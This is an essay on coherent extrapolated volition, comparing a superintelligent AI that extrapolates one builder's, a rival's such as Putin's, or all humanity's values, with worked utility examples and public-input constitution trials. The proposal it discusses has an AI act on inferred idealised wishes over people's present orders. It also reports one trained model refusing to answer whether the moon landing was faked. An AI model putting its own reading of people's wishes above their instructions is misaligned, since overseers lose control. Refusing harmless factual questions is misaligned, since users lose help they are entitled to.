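# Whose values to extrapolate: one person, a rival, or everyone

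## What it means to extrapolate one person's values or everyone's

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, should do. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were closer to the people they wish to be, and it would act on that rather than on their present orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay from the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

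Yudkowsky meant the AI to extrapolate the values of all humankind, but its builders could run much the same procedure on a few people, or on one. The choice of whose idealised values the AI acts on may matter very little if people who understood enough would mostly come to agree, and a great deal if they would not.

### Fred and the two boxes

Suppose one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him, because Fred wanted box A only for the diamond. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what a better-placed version of him would choose.

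This better-informed Fred knows only one fact that the real Fred doesn't, so most people would just say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then gives a harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI and the helper needs to know what code he would want a superintelligence to run. A Fred who could answer would have had years of education, faced moral questions that the present Fred doesn't know how to ask, and dropped many of his people's beliefs. The present Fred might not recognise him. Still, some of the present Fred's wishes are relevant. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

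Someone has to specify how to get from the real Fred to the informed one. Yudkowsky calls this extrapolation procedure the "dynamic". It starts from a readout or model of Fred's brain and whatever else the AI knows, does "something complicated", and produces an estimate of his volition. Calling a procedure extrapolation doesn't guarantee that its output reflects what Fred would want, since one could give the same name to a process that replaces Fred with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. Any claim about what a person would want after extrapolation is therefore partly a claim about the procedure.

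Yudkowsky describes the results with three measures, which he admits are ad hoc:

- Spread is unpredictability. If the best available forecast gives Fred a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, his volition about bananas has spread.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A person who would refuse the banana on getting it, and complain on not getting it, is muddled.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the result to the person as he is now. At short distance he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance he would need long education and argument, after which the answer would look obvious. At long distance he would find it incomprehensible, which is different from finding it outrageous.

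These measures limit what the AI may do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that humanity's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can follow. Yudkowsky argues that this is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake, but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Distance and spread weaken the case for requiring an action much faster than the case for forbidding one. Where spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

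### The parts of the definition

The first condition in the 2004 definition is that people "knew more", which the boxes illustrate. The next is that they "thought faster", which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. For example, someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, the same person would see and prefer a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.

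The third condition, that we "were more the people we wished we were", has a larger effect. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. An AI that could inspect Fred's mind finds that he hates Steve and made up the reason. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, that he hopes to outgrow hatred, and that this hope would deepen over the years. A less hateful Fred would look back on the plan with horror. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, and calls this a medium-distance result. The example comes out well because Fred already disapproves of his hatred. If he were at peace with hating Steve, the definition would not guarantee the same result.

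The fourth condition, "had grown up farther together", is about people developing in one another's company. Under the rest of the definition, the AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes converge and support one another, and it should extrapolate and interpret those wishes as people would want, even if that means rewriting the procedure.

A later and fuller statement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces one person's extrapolation to three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control. The third leaves open which parts of a person ought to control the others. Philosophers had proposed similar ideas long before. LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate has taken place, lists two forerunners among others. One is the "reflective equilibrium" of Rawls and Goodman, in which a person adjusts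 principles and particular judgments until they fit together. The other is the ideal advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton, which appeal to the advice of a fully informed version of oneself.

### From one person to many

Fred's hatred conflicts with his belief about hatred, and Fred's own wishes determine which one counts. The procedure establishes whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what his volition favours. The same applies to confusions. One commenter on Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) imagines someone who values the feeling of heat in the mouth without knowing that high temperature and spiciness are different things. On learning the difference, this person might value temperature, spiciness, both or neither. Which of these the extrapolation should arrive at depends only on how that person wishes it to go.

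Two people have no shared wish of that sort, so the AI needs a rule. Arbital suggests that if two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you bring one they both like. If there isn't one, you bring a juice that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, and toss a coin to decide whose preference to favor. This rule is reasonable, but somebody had to choose it, and someone else might have chosen to give the drink to whoever was thirstier. CEV's own rule is for the AI to act where people's extrapolated volitions agree or do not conflict strongly, taking into account how strongly people hold a preference as well as how many hold it. The AI would therefore protect people from another AI that turns people into paperclips if nearly everyone would want that protection, but it would not intervene over pizza toppings if people would still differ about them.

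Adding people also changes how the AI extrapolates each of them. Yudkowsky did not want to find out what a person would become by making decisions alone in a padded cell. People grow by dealing with others, and he hoped that an extrapolation that included those dealings would capture the social pressures that make people kinder. He has elsewhere left open whether Archimedes, thinking alone in a spacesuit, would ever arrive at modern moral views. A comparison between one person's extrapolated volition and everyone's may therefore vary both whose wishes count and whom each person interacts with while changing.

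Humanity's extrapolated values may also be easier to predict than one person's. As an illustration, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might be unable to predict how any one person would turn out, yet be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of humanity would agree on some proposition. If the AI extrapolates only one person, errors about different people can't average out, so an error about that person directly affects the result.

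How much it matters whose values are extrapolated depends on why people disagree. Yudkowsky points out that some disagreement comes from different beliefs about facts, some from poor reasoning, and some from impulses that people would rather not have. Extrapolation would reduce all three. If little else divides people, one person's extrapolated volition would resemble another's. But Yudkowsky doesn't measure how much disagreement would remain, and nobody has been able to run the procedure to find out. Arbital concedes that people probably do not all share the same underlying moral questions.

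Writers also disagree about whether "CEV" is the right name when only one person's values are extrapolated. Habryka's title applies it to one man, and a commenter objected that a single person has only an extrapolated volition, since "coherent" refers to combining many. Another commenter replied with a remark of Yudkowsky's, also reproduced in LessWrong's entry on CEV, that the word does not guarantee that an extrapolated volition will be coherent. It means that the AI should act only on the coherent parts, even when it extrapolates from one human. If that human's reflection could lead to several different conclusions, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not pick one itself. The various people someone might become can therefore have something like a disagreement, but it involves only that one person's wishes. This is a good reason to call the individual case "extrapolated volition"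 and keep "CEV" for the combination of many, although LessWrong notes that people often use "CEV" for one.

### Where the proposal stands

CEV is a proposal for what an AI should ideally do, meant for builders who are already extremely confident that they can make an AI pursue the goal they intend, even a complicated one. Arbital advises against it for a first project. It recommends that the first advanced AI carry out limited tasks, and suggests that a team might agree to attempt CEV with its second. The goal is open-ended and refers back to itself, and phrases such as "know more" depend on value judgments that an AI would first have to learn.

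Extrapolation also lacks an agreed mathematical definition. A commenter on Habryka's essay, who had worked on proposals of this type, argued that without one it makes little sense to ask whether a given person's result would be good. The existing ideas mostly involve running a simulation for a long time, and a simulated person might go mad in it. (Another commenter praised an attempt by June Ku to formalise CEV.) Habryka replied that a defective procedure is no reason to expect Putin's result in particular to be worse. That is a fair reply when comparing people, provided that the defect does not affect some minds more than others. It is less useful when the alternative is a future with nobody in it, because a procedure that ruins whoever goes through it makes every human option worse.

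Yudkowsky, who invented CEV, declared his essay on it obsolete within the essay itself, two days after writing it. His retraction was fairly specific. He had conflated CEV as a starting procedure, which asks humanity what it wants and may then replace itself, with CEV as a "Nice Place To Live", a lasting arrangement. He now thought that his rules about how much agreement the AI needs before acting, along with the strong veto for distant selves, belonged to the lasting arrangement. A system that begins by requiring compromise may never be able to drop that requirement. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

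In a 2026 online exchange, one participant wrote that Yudkowsky had disavowed CEV almost immediately and that nobody really defended it. Others replied that he had not disavowed it, and that they would defend it themselves as a way to think about sharing the gains from AI fairly. They attributed the impression to his later statements that CEV is far too hard for a first attempt at superintelligence. The first participant then conceded that "disavowed" was probably the wrong word, and on this evidence it was. But Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic about implementing CEV. In a note he added to Arbital's page in 2023, he wrote that it was probably a bad thing for humans of ordinary intelligence to try at all, even with a long time to deliberate.

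### Four futures to rank

Whether it matters whose values an AI extrapolates depends on who is judging. According to LessWrong's explanation of the moral theory that goes with the proposal, the result of extrapolating a person's values at a given moment determines what that person means by "right" at that moment. A pill that made you want to kill would not make killing right, because the meaning of "right" would still depend on the values you had before taking it. But two people whose extrapolated values differ could rank the same futures differently without either being mistaken.

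Anyone judging these options has four futures to rank. An AI might act on the judge's own extrapolated volition, a rival's, or everyone's, or the future might be empty, with no people or other minds whose lives have value. Habryka ranks his own first, Putin's below it, and an empty future well below both. He thinks broad representation matters but does not say where he would rank everyone's. The commenter Thane Ruthenis, replying to him, currently expects Putin's control of such an AI to be worse than extinction, but allows that reflection might rid Putin of the cruelty behind this fear. Whether a rival's extrapolated values would be good is a separate question.

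A judge's ranking of the outcomes is not enough to guide a choice, because it also matters how much better one outcome is than another. Let a judge's own extrapolated volition be worth 1 and an empty future 0. A rival's extrapolated volition is worth 0.9 if the judge is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 90% chance of the judge's own and a 10% chance of an empty future. The figures below are invented for three imaginary judges.

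| Judge | Own | Everyone's | Rival's | Empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna expects reflection to bring people together | 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Boris expects lasting differences, but no cruelty | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Clara expects the rival to stay cruel | 1 | 0.4 | −2 | 0 |

Suppose each of them must choose between the rival's future for certain and a coin toss between their own future and an empty one. The toss is worth 0.5. Anna takes the rival's future. Boris takes the toss, though he ranks the four futures in the same order as Anna. Clara also takes the toss, because she prefers even an empty future to the rival's. If the certain offer is everyone's extrapolated volition instead, Anna and Boris accept it and Clara still prefers the toss. All three rank everyone's extrapolated volition between their own and the rival's, but someone who thought better of a particular opponent than of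 humankind at large would rank it below that opponent's.

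## Extrapolating only the people who build the AI

Anna, Boris and Clara disagreed about a lot, but each ranked their own extrapolated volition first. Unlike most people, those who build the AI can act on such a ranking, because they choose the AI's extrapolation base, the set of people whose volitions it extrapolates and counts. They could include only their own team, or only one member of it. A short argument for this choice applies to altruistic builders as well as selfish ones.

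### The argument by a builder's own lights

Suppose Boris leads the project. If the AI extrapolates only his volition, it brings about b, the available future that his extrapolated self would value most. Let e be the future it would bring about if it extrapolated everyone, and let V measure how much the extrapolated Boris values a future. Then V(b) ≥ V(e), because no available future has a higher V than b, so Boris loses nothing by his own extrapolated values if the AI leaves everyone else out.

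Altruism doesn't change this, because V already includes any concern Boris has for other people. If all he wants is for others to get what they would want on reflection, an AI that extrapolates only Boris will find out what that is and do it, so he will value that future as much as one where the AI extrapolates everyone. His extrapolated self will realise it if including everyone is right, and will then include them, whereas including everyone from the start could make a mistake permanent.

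Arbital comes close to endorsing this argument when it discusses whether CEV should extrapolate all mammals. It gives two reasons not to. First, if animals ought to have a say, humans' extrapolated volitions will give them one, whereas including animals from the start could make an error permanent. Second, caring about animals' welfare is different from wanting to follow their extrapolated wishes, which might be horrible. Animals might, for instance, choose a world where they rule as god-emperors over other, suffering animals. Arbital admits that builders could use both reasons to exclude every human except themselves. They could care about the rest of humanity without giving it a vote, and trust their extrapolated selves to grant the vote if it turned out to be a good idea.

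A narrow base therefore gives the builders the option of broadening it later. But the inequality assumes that any future the AI could reach from the broad base, it could also reach from the narrow one. This may be false if Boris cares how a future came about. He might value a world in which nobody ever took the decision away from everyone else, and an AI that started from Boris alone can't give him that, even if its first act is to hand the decision back.

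The argument for excluding the public also gives each member of the team a reason to exclude the others. In a team of twelve, each member, judging by their own values, would favour a base containing only themselves. If they agree to share the base, they must have some other reason, perhaps that they need one another or that sharing is fair. They would then have to explain why that reason applies to all twelve members but to no one outside the team.

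A builder's ordinary affection for other people would leave outsiders better off than if he cared for nobody, but it would not give them anything like an equal say. He might reassure them that he cares about his friends and family, they care about theirs, and a few steps of this reach nearly everybody. But the concern shrinks quickly with each step. If Boris gives a friend's wishes a tenth of the weight of his own, and the friend does the same for the next person, that person's wishes count for only a hundredth as much as Boris's.

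This reassurance is also hard to reconcile with another common reason for a narrow base, that everyone's extrapolated volition might contain something repugnant. A narrow base does little to protect the builders from that if their volition and everyone's would lead to much the same future, and if the two would differ, the AI will overrule other people on exactly the points where they and the builders disagree most. The most sensible reading is that the builders would respect other people's wishes except where the builders found the result intolerable. They may promise this honestly, but they would also decide what counts as intolerable.

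### When the extrapolation goes wrong

Boris has to make the choice now, but V belongs to his extrapolated self. He can't inspect that self beforehand, and he may be mistaken about what it would value. He may also misjudge the AI's competence, and if the AI extrapolates only his mind, no other minds would outweigh a mistake about his.

The earlier comparison used invented values in which each judge's own extrapolated volition was worth 1 and an empty future 0, while everyone's was worth 0.95 to Anna, 0.6 to Boris and 0.4 to Clara. Suppose the AI has probability r of misreading a lone person so badly that the result is worth no more than an empty future, and that such errors roughly cancel across humanity. Extrapolating only oneself is then worth 1 − r, so Anna should prefer extrapolating everyone once r exceeds 5%, Boris once it exceeds 40%, and Clara once it exceeds 60%. People who expect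 reflection to bring everyone together have the least to gain from extrapolating only themselves, so a smaller risk of error should be enough to make them prefer extrapolating everyone.

A fault in the procedure itself doesn't favor either option. If the method has a probability s of ruining whatever mind it works on, both options lose the same fraction of their value, so the comparison between 1 − r and the value of everyone's volition doesn't change. An argument for extrapolating many people therefore has to rest on errors that vary from person to person.

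The same goes for flaws that the AI reads correctly. A builder might be a psychopath, or have a milder coldness that he has never noticed and doesn't want to lose. Extrapolation might not remove it, since Fred's hatred of Steve was removed only because Fred already disapproved of hatred. The flawed builder would see nothing wrong with the result. But his eleven colleagues have a strong reason to object, and so does he now if he isn't sure that he is free of such a flaw.

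### A similar group, or a wise one

A small group of similar people has a practical advantage over a larger one, because its members' extrapolated volitions would conflict less often. Suppose most people would want an end to ageing, while a minority would still believe, after reflection, that death is good for people. An AI that extrapolated a broad group and required a high level of agreement might leave ageing alone, whereas one that extrapolated only like-minded engineers would go ahead and end it. With a small group, the AI would also have fewer minds to model, and its builders would not need to decide what to do about people who refuse to take part.

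However, agreement within a group is weak evidence that the group is right. Similar people share blind spots as well as values, and combining their views does not remove a mistake they all make. Engineers who have never thought about some way of harming people may show perfect coherence in allowing it.

Some people in online debates about CEV have therefore suggested choosing the group for its quality, usually giving the example of living winners of the scientific Nobel Prizes. The laureates are a small group, a fairly neutral political choice, and easy to agree on without much discussion. Supporters expect that people who dedicated their lives to science would be more likely than average to turn out kind when extrapolated. They think excluding everyone else matters little compared with the future happiness and suffering at stake.

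Critics answered that committees award these prizes for discoveries, which have no obvious connection with kindness. Laureates stand out mostly for their intelligence, which extrapolation is supposed to give everyone. They also have similar backgrounds and may have large egos. If the problem is that billions of people are hard to model, a lottery would solve it without anyone having to judge who is best. A fairly small random sample can still include uncommon views. If 1% of people hold some view, a random group of 100 has about a 37% chance of including none of them (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), but for a group of 1,000 the chance is only about 1 in 23,000.

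In the questions and answers at the end of his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky responds to a more general version of the proposal. A questioner suggests that a rare individual or group may have a better vision than the majority, perhaps even the one most people would reach once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky replies that extrapolation is already meant to estimate what people would decide once they were wise enough. The AI also has no independent measure of wisdom, so it has to extrapolate from somebody's present judgment of what wisdom is.

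So someone must supply the standard for picking the wise. The builders could write their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the AI and have it look for leaders who meet them. Yudkowsky calls this "taking over the world by proxy", since the builders would be choosing the rulers, and he doubts that anyone would want terrorists with an AI project to do the same. He also points out that the best people alive may not be good enough. The AI would then have to extrapolate them further, and if extrapolation can improve the best people, there is no obvious reason not to extrapolate everyone.

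That last step is weaker than the rest. People who start with different values may still differ after extrapolation, so better starting values could still lead to a better result. The objection about proxies is harder to answer. Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision, and that the builders' technical choices could have enormous effects even if they include everyone. But builders who include everyone don't have to rank people by merit, which removes one of the easiest ways for them to favour themselves without noticing.

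### Someone with unusual values

The argument by one's own lights is most persuasive for a person whose values few others share. Tomasik describes himself as such a case in *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal. Utilitarians judge outcomes by the happiness and suffering in them, and one commenter thought Tomasik was most unusual in how much more weight he gave to suffering than to happiness. Tomasik worries about wild animals, most of which he thinks lead terrible lives, and about simulated minds that could suffer in vast numbers.

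Tomasik would accept a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, but he writes that "humanity's values are not my values". He says some people want to spread life through the universe regardless of the suffering in it. Others want to leave nature alone, to create new universes in a laboratory because it would be cool, or to have members of other religions suffer eternal torment. He hopes people would drop some of these wishes if they learned more, but he expects other wishes to survive. He gives the example of abortion, on which nonreligious people have thought hard and still reached opposite conclusions.

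He even considers it possible that promoting CEV would do harm on balance, because it would make an AI that turned everything into paperclips less likely, and such an AI might produce far less suffering than one that carried out humanity's wishes. Someone who believed this would rank everyone's extrapolated volition below an empty future, which none of the three imaginary judges did.

The rule that strongly held preferences count for more gives people like Tomasik some protection. Arbital argues that an animal-rights activist would not need to seize control of the AI, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet their needs in other ways. A small group that felt strongly could therefore prevail over a nearly indifferent majority. The rule would protect Tomasik less if most people strongly wanted to fill the galaxy with life and he wanted to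 prevent the suffering that would result.

Tomasik was not building an AI, so having one extrapolate only his own volition was not an option. He expected a military or a company to build the first very powerful AI and give it that institution's values, and he thought CEV would almost certainly never happen. He advised spreading concern for animal suffering before then, so that even the executives in charge would share some of it. He reasoned that plenty of people could support something as general as CEV, so an extra supporter of a neglected cause would achieve more. This is sound advice about where to direct one's effort if he is right about who will decide, but it is a poor reason for him to want builders to extrapolate only themselves. He has no particular reason to expect strangers at a defence ministry to share his values more than humanity at large does.

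Tomasik also doubted that his willingness to compromise would lead others to compromise. He later wrote, in a note about his views as of 2013–2014, that he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV and to compromise between value systems, although he remained apprehensive about what CEV might conclude. Cooperation, he wrote, means not getting everything you want "in order to avoid getting nothing at all". This reasoning suits someone with unusual values and little power, who without a compromise would likely get a future that someone else chose.

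### Temptation inside the project, opposition outside it

Moral hazard, in this debate, is the temptation for builders to use their position to take over the future. If the extrapolation base includes only builders, everyone involved has a large personal stake in who counts as one. They would have to decide whether to include investors, engineers who resigned the previous month, and colleagues who might be in the way. The incentive to narrow the base never disappears, because each person would judge a base of only themselves to be best.

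CEV is supposed to keep this temptation small, and Yudkowsky thinks builders are "ordinary shmucks" who haven't earned a bigger vote than anyone else. But extrapolating everyone does not remove the temptation entirely. Arbital illustrates this with ancient Greeks who build a superintelligence. If they wrote in their own values directly, they would ask for glorious deaths in battle. Suppose they build a CEV mechanism instead, but look at its output before switching it on. They see a future without glorious deaths, are horrified, and change it. If they refuse to look, they may miss a fatal technical fault. One possible compromise is to let a single person look and answer only yes or no, with the builders learning nothing more after a no.

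Under a similar rule of Yudkowsky's, builders who dislike what they see may stop the AI but must not steer it. If the first attempt fails, they may try another plausible definition of what humanity wants, up to about three in total. Choosing among three options gives the builders log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the outcome, while choosing among sixteen would give them 4 bits. He would call it gerrymandering if they searched the options for one that suited them especially well. Arbital adds a practical reason to limit the number of attempts. After a dozen, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

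None of these limits would mean much with a builders-only base. There the builders have already steered, by choosing themselves.

People outside the project would have a reason to resist it. Arbital makes this argument after admitting that its first two reasons for leaving out animals could also justify excluding most humans. Its third reason is that animals are not funding the project or allowing it to go ahead, and will not get angry at people who try to take over the world with no concern for fairness. Humans may do all of these things. If Alice tells Carol and Dennis that the AI should follow her extrapolated volition and not Bob's, she has to persuade them that hers is closer to theirs. Arbital suggests that by that point they might as well agree to extrapolate everyone.

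Part of this answer depends on how much outsiders can do. A project that worked in secret, or had enough money and needed no permission, could ignore their anger. Arbital uses the same reasoning to leave out the dead, who can't complain, even those who contributed to the subject, such as the mathematician I. J. Good. Yet it would include small children and tribes that have never heard of AI, who can't do much either. Its reasons are that ignoring powerless living people would be a "jerk" thing to do, that they will have to live in the resulting future, that their relatives might take offence, and that the boundary should stay simple. Of these, only the relatives' offence could cause trouble for the project. The threat of opposition therefore can't justify the broad base by itself, and the case for it depends largely on fairness.

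A reader of Arbital's page argued that if the purpose is to avoid a fight, each person should get enough influence to have no incentive to break the agreement. Equal weights would take away nearly all the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, who are best placed to wreck the plan. The reader thought vastly more resources would remove the conflict for people who just want to live happy lives, but not for people who care about how the whole world turns out. This is a good objection to treating equality as the obvious peace settlement, but it supports giving powerful people extra weight rather than including only the builders.

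Opposition to a narrow base can give a builder reason to choose a broad one. Suppose a project that includes everyone has an 80% chance of finishing safely. A project that extrapolates only its leader has a 50% chance, because staff leave and governments interfere, and even if it finishes safely, there is a 10% chance that the AI misreads him. If any failure counts as an empty future, the narrow base is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to whichever judge leads the project. The broad base is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 to Boris, so he should include everyone even though he would rather not. It is worth only 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to Clara, so she would still extrapolate only herself. If opposition only delayed the project, Boris would choose the narrow base too.

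There is some evidence about how the public would react. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, had YouGov survey 51,993 people in the United States in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The figure was 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, and 71% of respondents overall, wanted the government to have a role in developing and regulating AI. YouGov didn't ask about extrapolated volition, but people who don't trust a company with ordinary decisions about AI would probably object to its staff deciding everything else.

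### How far builders' values differ from the public's

Extrapolating only the builders would matter less if they wanted roughly what other people want. Nobody can compare extrapolated volitions, but two AI companies have compared their own rules for chatbots with the opinions of about a thousand members of the public.

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, ran the first of these trials in 2023. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a written list of principles that the model uses to judge which of two responses is better. The company had written its own list, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For the trial, it invited a roughly representative group of American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public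 input process*, 2023).

For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 people to match the adult population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out anyone who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on one another's statements. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on the company's constitution. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275.

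To choose among these, the researchers divided participants into two groups according to how they had voted. For each statement, they estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities. For example, if 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose that cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as the company's.

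About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality, and on being easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended to describe behaviour to encourage, while the company's tended to describe behaviour to avoid. The two differed more in emphasis than in principle. Participants also mostly agreed with one another. On a scale from 0 (everyone votes the same way) to 1 (an even split), the median statement scored 0.25.

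Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of knowledge (72.3% against 72.4%) and mathematics (85.6% against 85.2%), and human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, with a relatively large improvement on disability. The researchers measured no shift to the left or right, although the public's model more often declined to give political opinions. It was more forthcoming on some factual controversies. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the model with the company's constitution refused to answer.

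This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that builders and the public have similar values, but the trial's design favoured agreement. Statements that sharply divided the two groups of participants could not get into the public's constitution, so comparing the two documents reveals little about conflicts within the public. The other document was a company's published rules, which may not match what its staff would want for themselves if they could choose a future. All the participants were American. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the trial as a step towards more democratic alignment but warns that it involved a kind of majority rule. That warning is partly right. The scoring prevented the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one, but it did not protect minorities too small to form their own group.

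OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international exercise, which compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published document on how its models should behave. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best response. A model applying the Model Spec then ranked the same responses and agreed with participants about 80% of the time. The largest gaps were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

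The 80% depends on which prompts OpenAI selected and on how its model interpreted an ambiguous document. The company also notes that it had already trained this model on data about human preferences, which could affect the rankings. What happened to the disagreements may be more informative. OpenAI's staff and models turned them into proposed changes to the Model Spec. The public's role was advisory, and internal reviewers adopted some of the changes, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's order of authority. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant.

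That was still the arrangement in 2026. OpenAI wrote in March that it was continuing to invest in public feedback of this kind. In *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said he had helped write Claude's constitution. Anthropic has meanwhile consulted far more people than it did in 2023, but about other things. The survey of nearly 52,000 Americans covered their attitudes to AI, such as a widespread fear of losing jobs. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer talked to Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and concerns. Participants did not write rules for a model in either study.

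All of these exercises measured present opinions, not extrapolated ones. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged each case separately, without weighing one principle against another, and that people would need more context and time to deliberate. Even with both, the results would fall far short of extrapolation, which might erase the remaining differences between builders and the public or reveal new ones. One prompt in the Anthropic trial was a complaint about a shopper with too many items in the quick checkout line. Builders and the public can agree on how a chatbot should answer that and still want very different things from a superintelligence.

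## Extrapolating a rival: the case of Vladimir Putin

Anyone the builders leave out has to live in a future shaped by someone else's values. Many people find this much more alarming when those values belong to a rival, a person or group whose present aims oppose their own. Some would risk human extinction to prevent it. In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka argues that they are mostly mistaken, even about Putin, whom he considers pretty bad.

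Habryka wrote the essay quickly in April 2026 and hoped that someone would later make a better case. He chose Putin because of a joke he had seen online, not because Russia is likely to build such an AI first (a commenter put the chance at about zero). Putin stands for any powerful person one considers bad. On policy, Habryka has in mind the people who say that the United States must build advanced AI before China does, and who would rather hurry than slow down and risk an AI that follows Xi Jinping's values. Habryka thinks it is much better for someone to win this contest than for no one to win it.

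His claim is limited to a Putin who has everything he wants, faces no pressure to keep control of Russia, and can make himself wiser and learn any fact. He compares the result only with an empty future and with the result of extrapolating a random non-human mammal or a current chatbot left to its own devices. He expects most animals and AI systems to end up with values far from ours, so he does not assume that all minds agree once they are wise enough. He also allows that humans may diverge radically from one another.

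The online essay *some biases and selection effects in ai risk discourse* contains a simpler form of the argument, that nearly everything people stand to gain comes from getting some utopia instead of everyone dying, and very little comes from getting the right utopia. A reader objected that one person's utopia may be worse than death for another. Habryka's essay in effect answers this objection using the case of Putin, for whom it seems especially plausible.

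### Why a dictator's values may be better than his record

Habryka first argues that people overrate the evil of their enemies. People in most countries believe that hostile states have evil leaders and that their own leaders are just. They would probably believe this whatever the leaders were like, so the belief is weak evidence about any one leader. People also tend to assume that someone who is evil in one way is evil in every way. Habryka guesses that Putin is more evil than about 90% of people.

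Few people rule an autocracy, so those who do must be exceptional in some respect. Habryka thinks they are exceptional mostly in competence, although he accepts that evil and power are correlated to some extent. Some commenters doubted that competence and evil can be separated so easily. One argued that a dictator's main skill is preventing rivals from organising, and that Stalin prevented a palace coup by being paranoid. Another pointed out that anyone with great power will hurt people, which discourages those who mind hurting others from seeking power.

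In a follow-up debate in May 2026, one participant compared this reasoning to claiming that people who love running must excel at baseball because baseball players have to run. A politician who enjoys an opponent's loss for its own sake will waste effort on causing it and find fewer allies. This is a good reply to the claim that sadists have an advantage in politics, but it is less convincing about people who simply don't care whom they hurt, because their indifference does little to hinder their rise to power.

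Habryka draws on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book about how rulers keep power, to explain the cruelty that leaders do show. He says that a ruler who depends on a small circle of supporters has to buy them off, crush rivals and suppress everyone else, whatever he would prefer. Putin probably doesn't enjoy faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. He probably does love adoration and respect, but his admirers don't need to suffer to provide them. If an AI made Putin permanently safe, he would no longer have a reason to do most of these things.

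History offers rough evidence against the idea that security alone makes a ruler kinder. One commenter recalled that Stalin and the Kim dynasty in North Korea became more brutal and stranger once nobody could check them. A participant in the May debate had looked at hereditary rulers who lived under little pressure. About half seemed to have ruled fairly well, while the others listened to the nobles around them and neglected the commoners. Neither person studied the question systematically. Even Stalin had to worry about coups, so he never had the safety that Habryka imagines, and he had no wise adviser to help him reflect.

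Cruelty that began as a means of keeping power may also have become something the ruler values for itself. The commenter who asked for a mathematical definition of extrapolation raised this possibility, and thought that plenty of people would defend their own ruthlessness if someone offered to remove it. Habryka replied that ordinary moral reflection works against such accidental attachments, because people get bored, imagine how their lives might have gone differently, and try not to let chance events decide what they care about. This seems right for a habit that its owner regards as an accident, but a man who is proud of his ruthlessness may regard it as the best thing his career taught him.

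Habryka expects the vast majority of people, including most of those we call bad, to want a world full of happy, fulfilled beings who tell stories that humans would find interesting. Putin and Xi have friends and people they love, share a sense of beauty with most humans, and want their countries to prosper. The beings in this future might be copies of the ruler, his children, or strange new minds. So a future could be good in Habryka's sense without containing anyone the judge knows, or anyone like them.

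### Accidental suffering and revenge

A ruler who wishes nobody harm might still fill the universe with suffering as a by-product, much as people who want cheap meat have given us factory farms. Habryka replies that a person who wanted only meat, and could design anything, would make a mass of muscle and fat cells that grew on its own, or something closer to a factory, rather than a sentient cow. Likewise, he thinks suffering probably exists because it was useful in evolution, and that a mind designed from scratch for a different purpose would not need it. If the most efficient design did suffer, a ruler who cared even very slightly about suffering would pick another.

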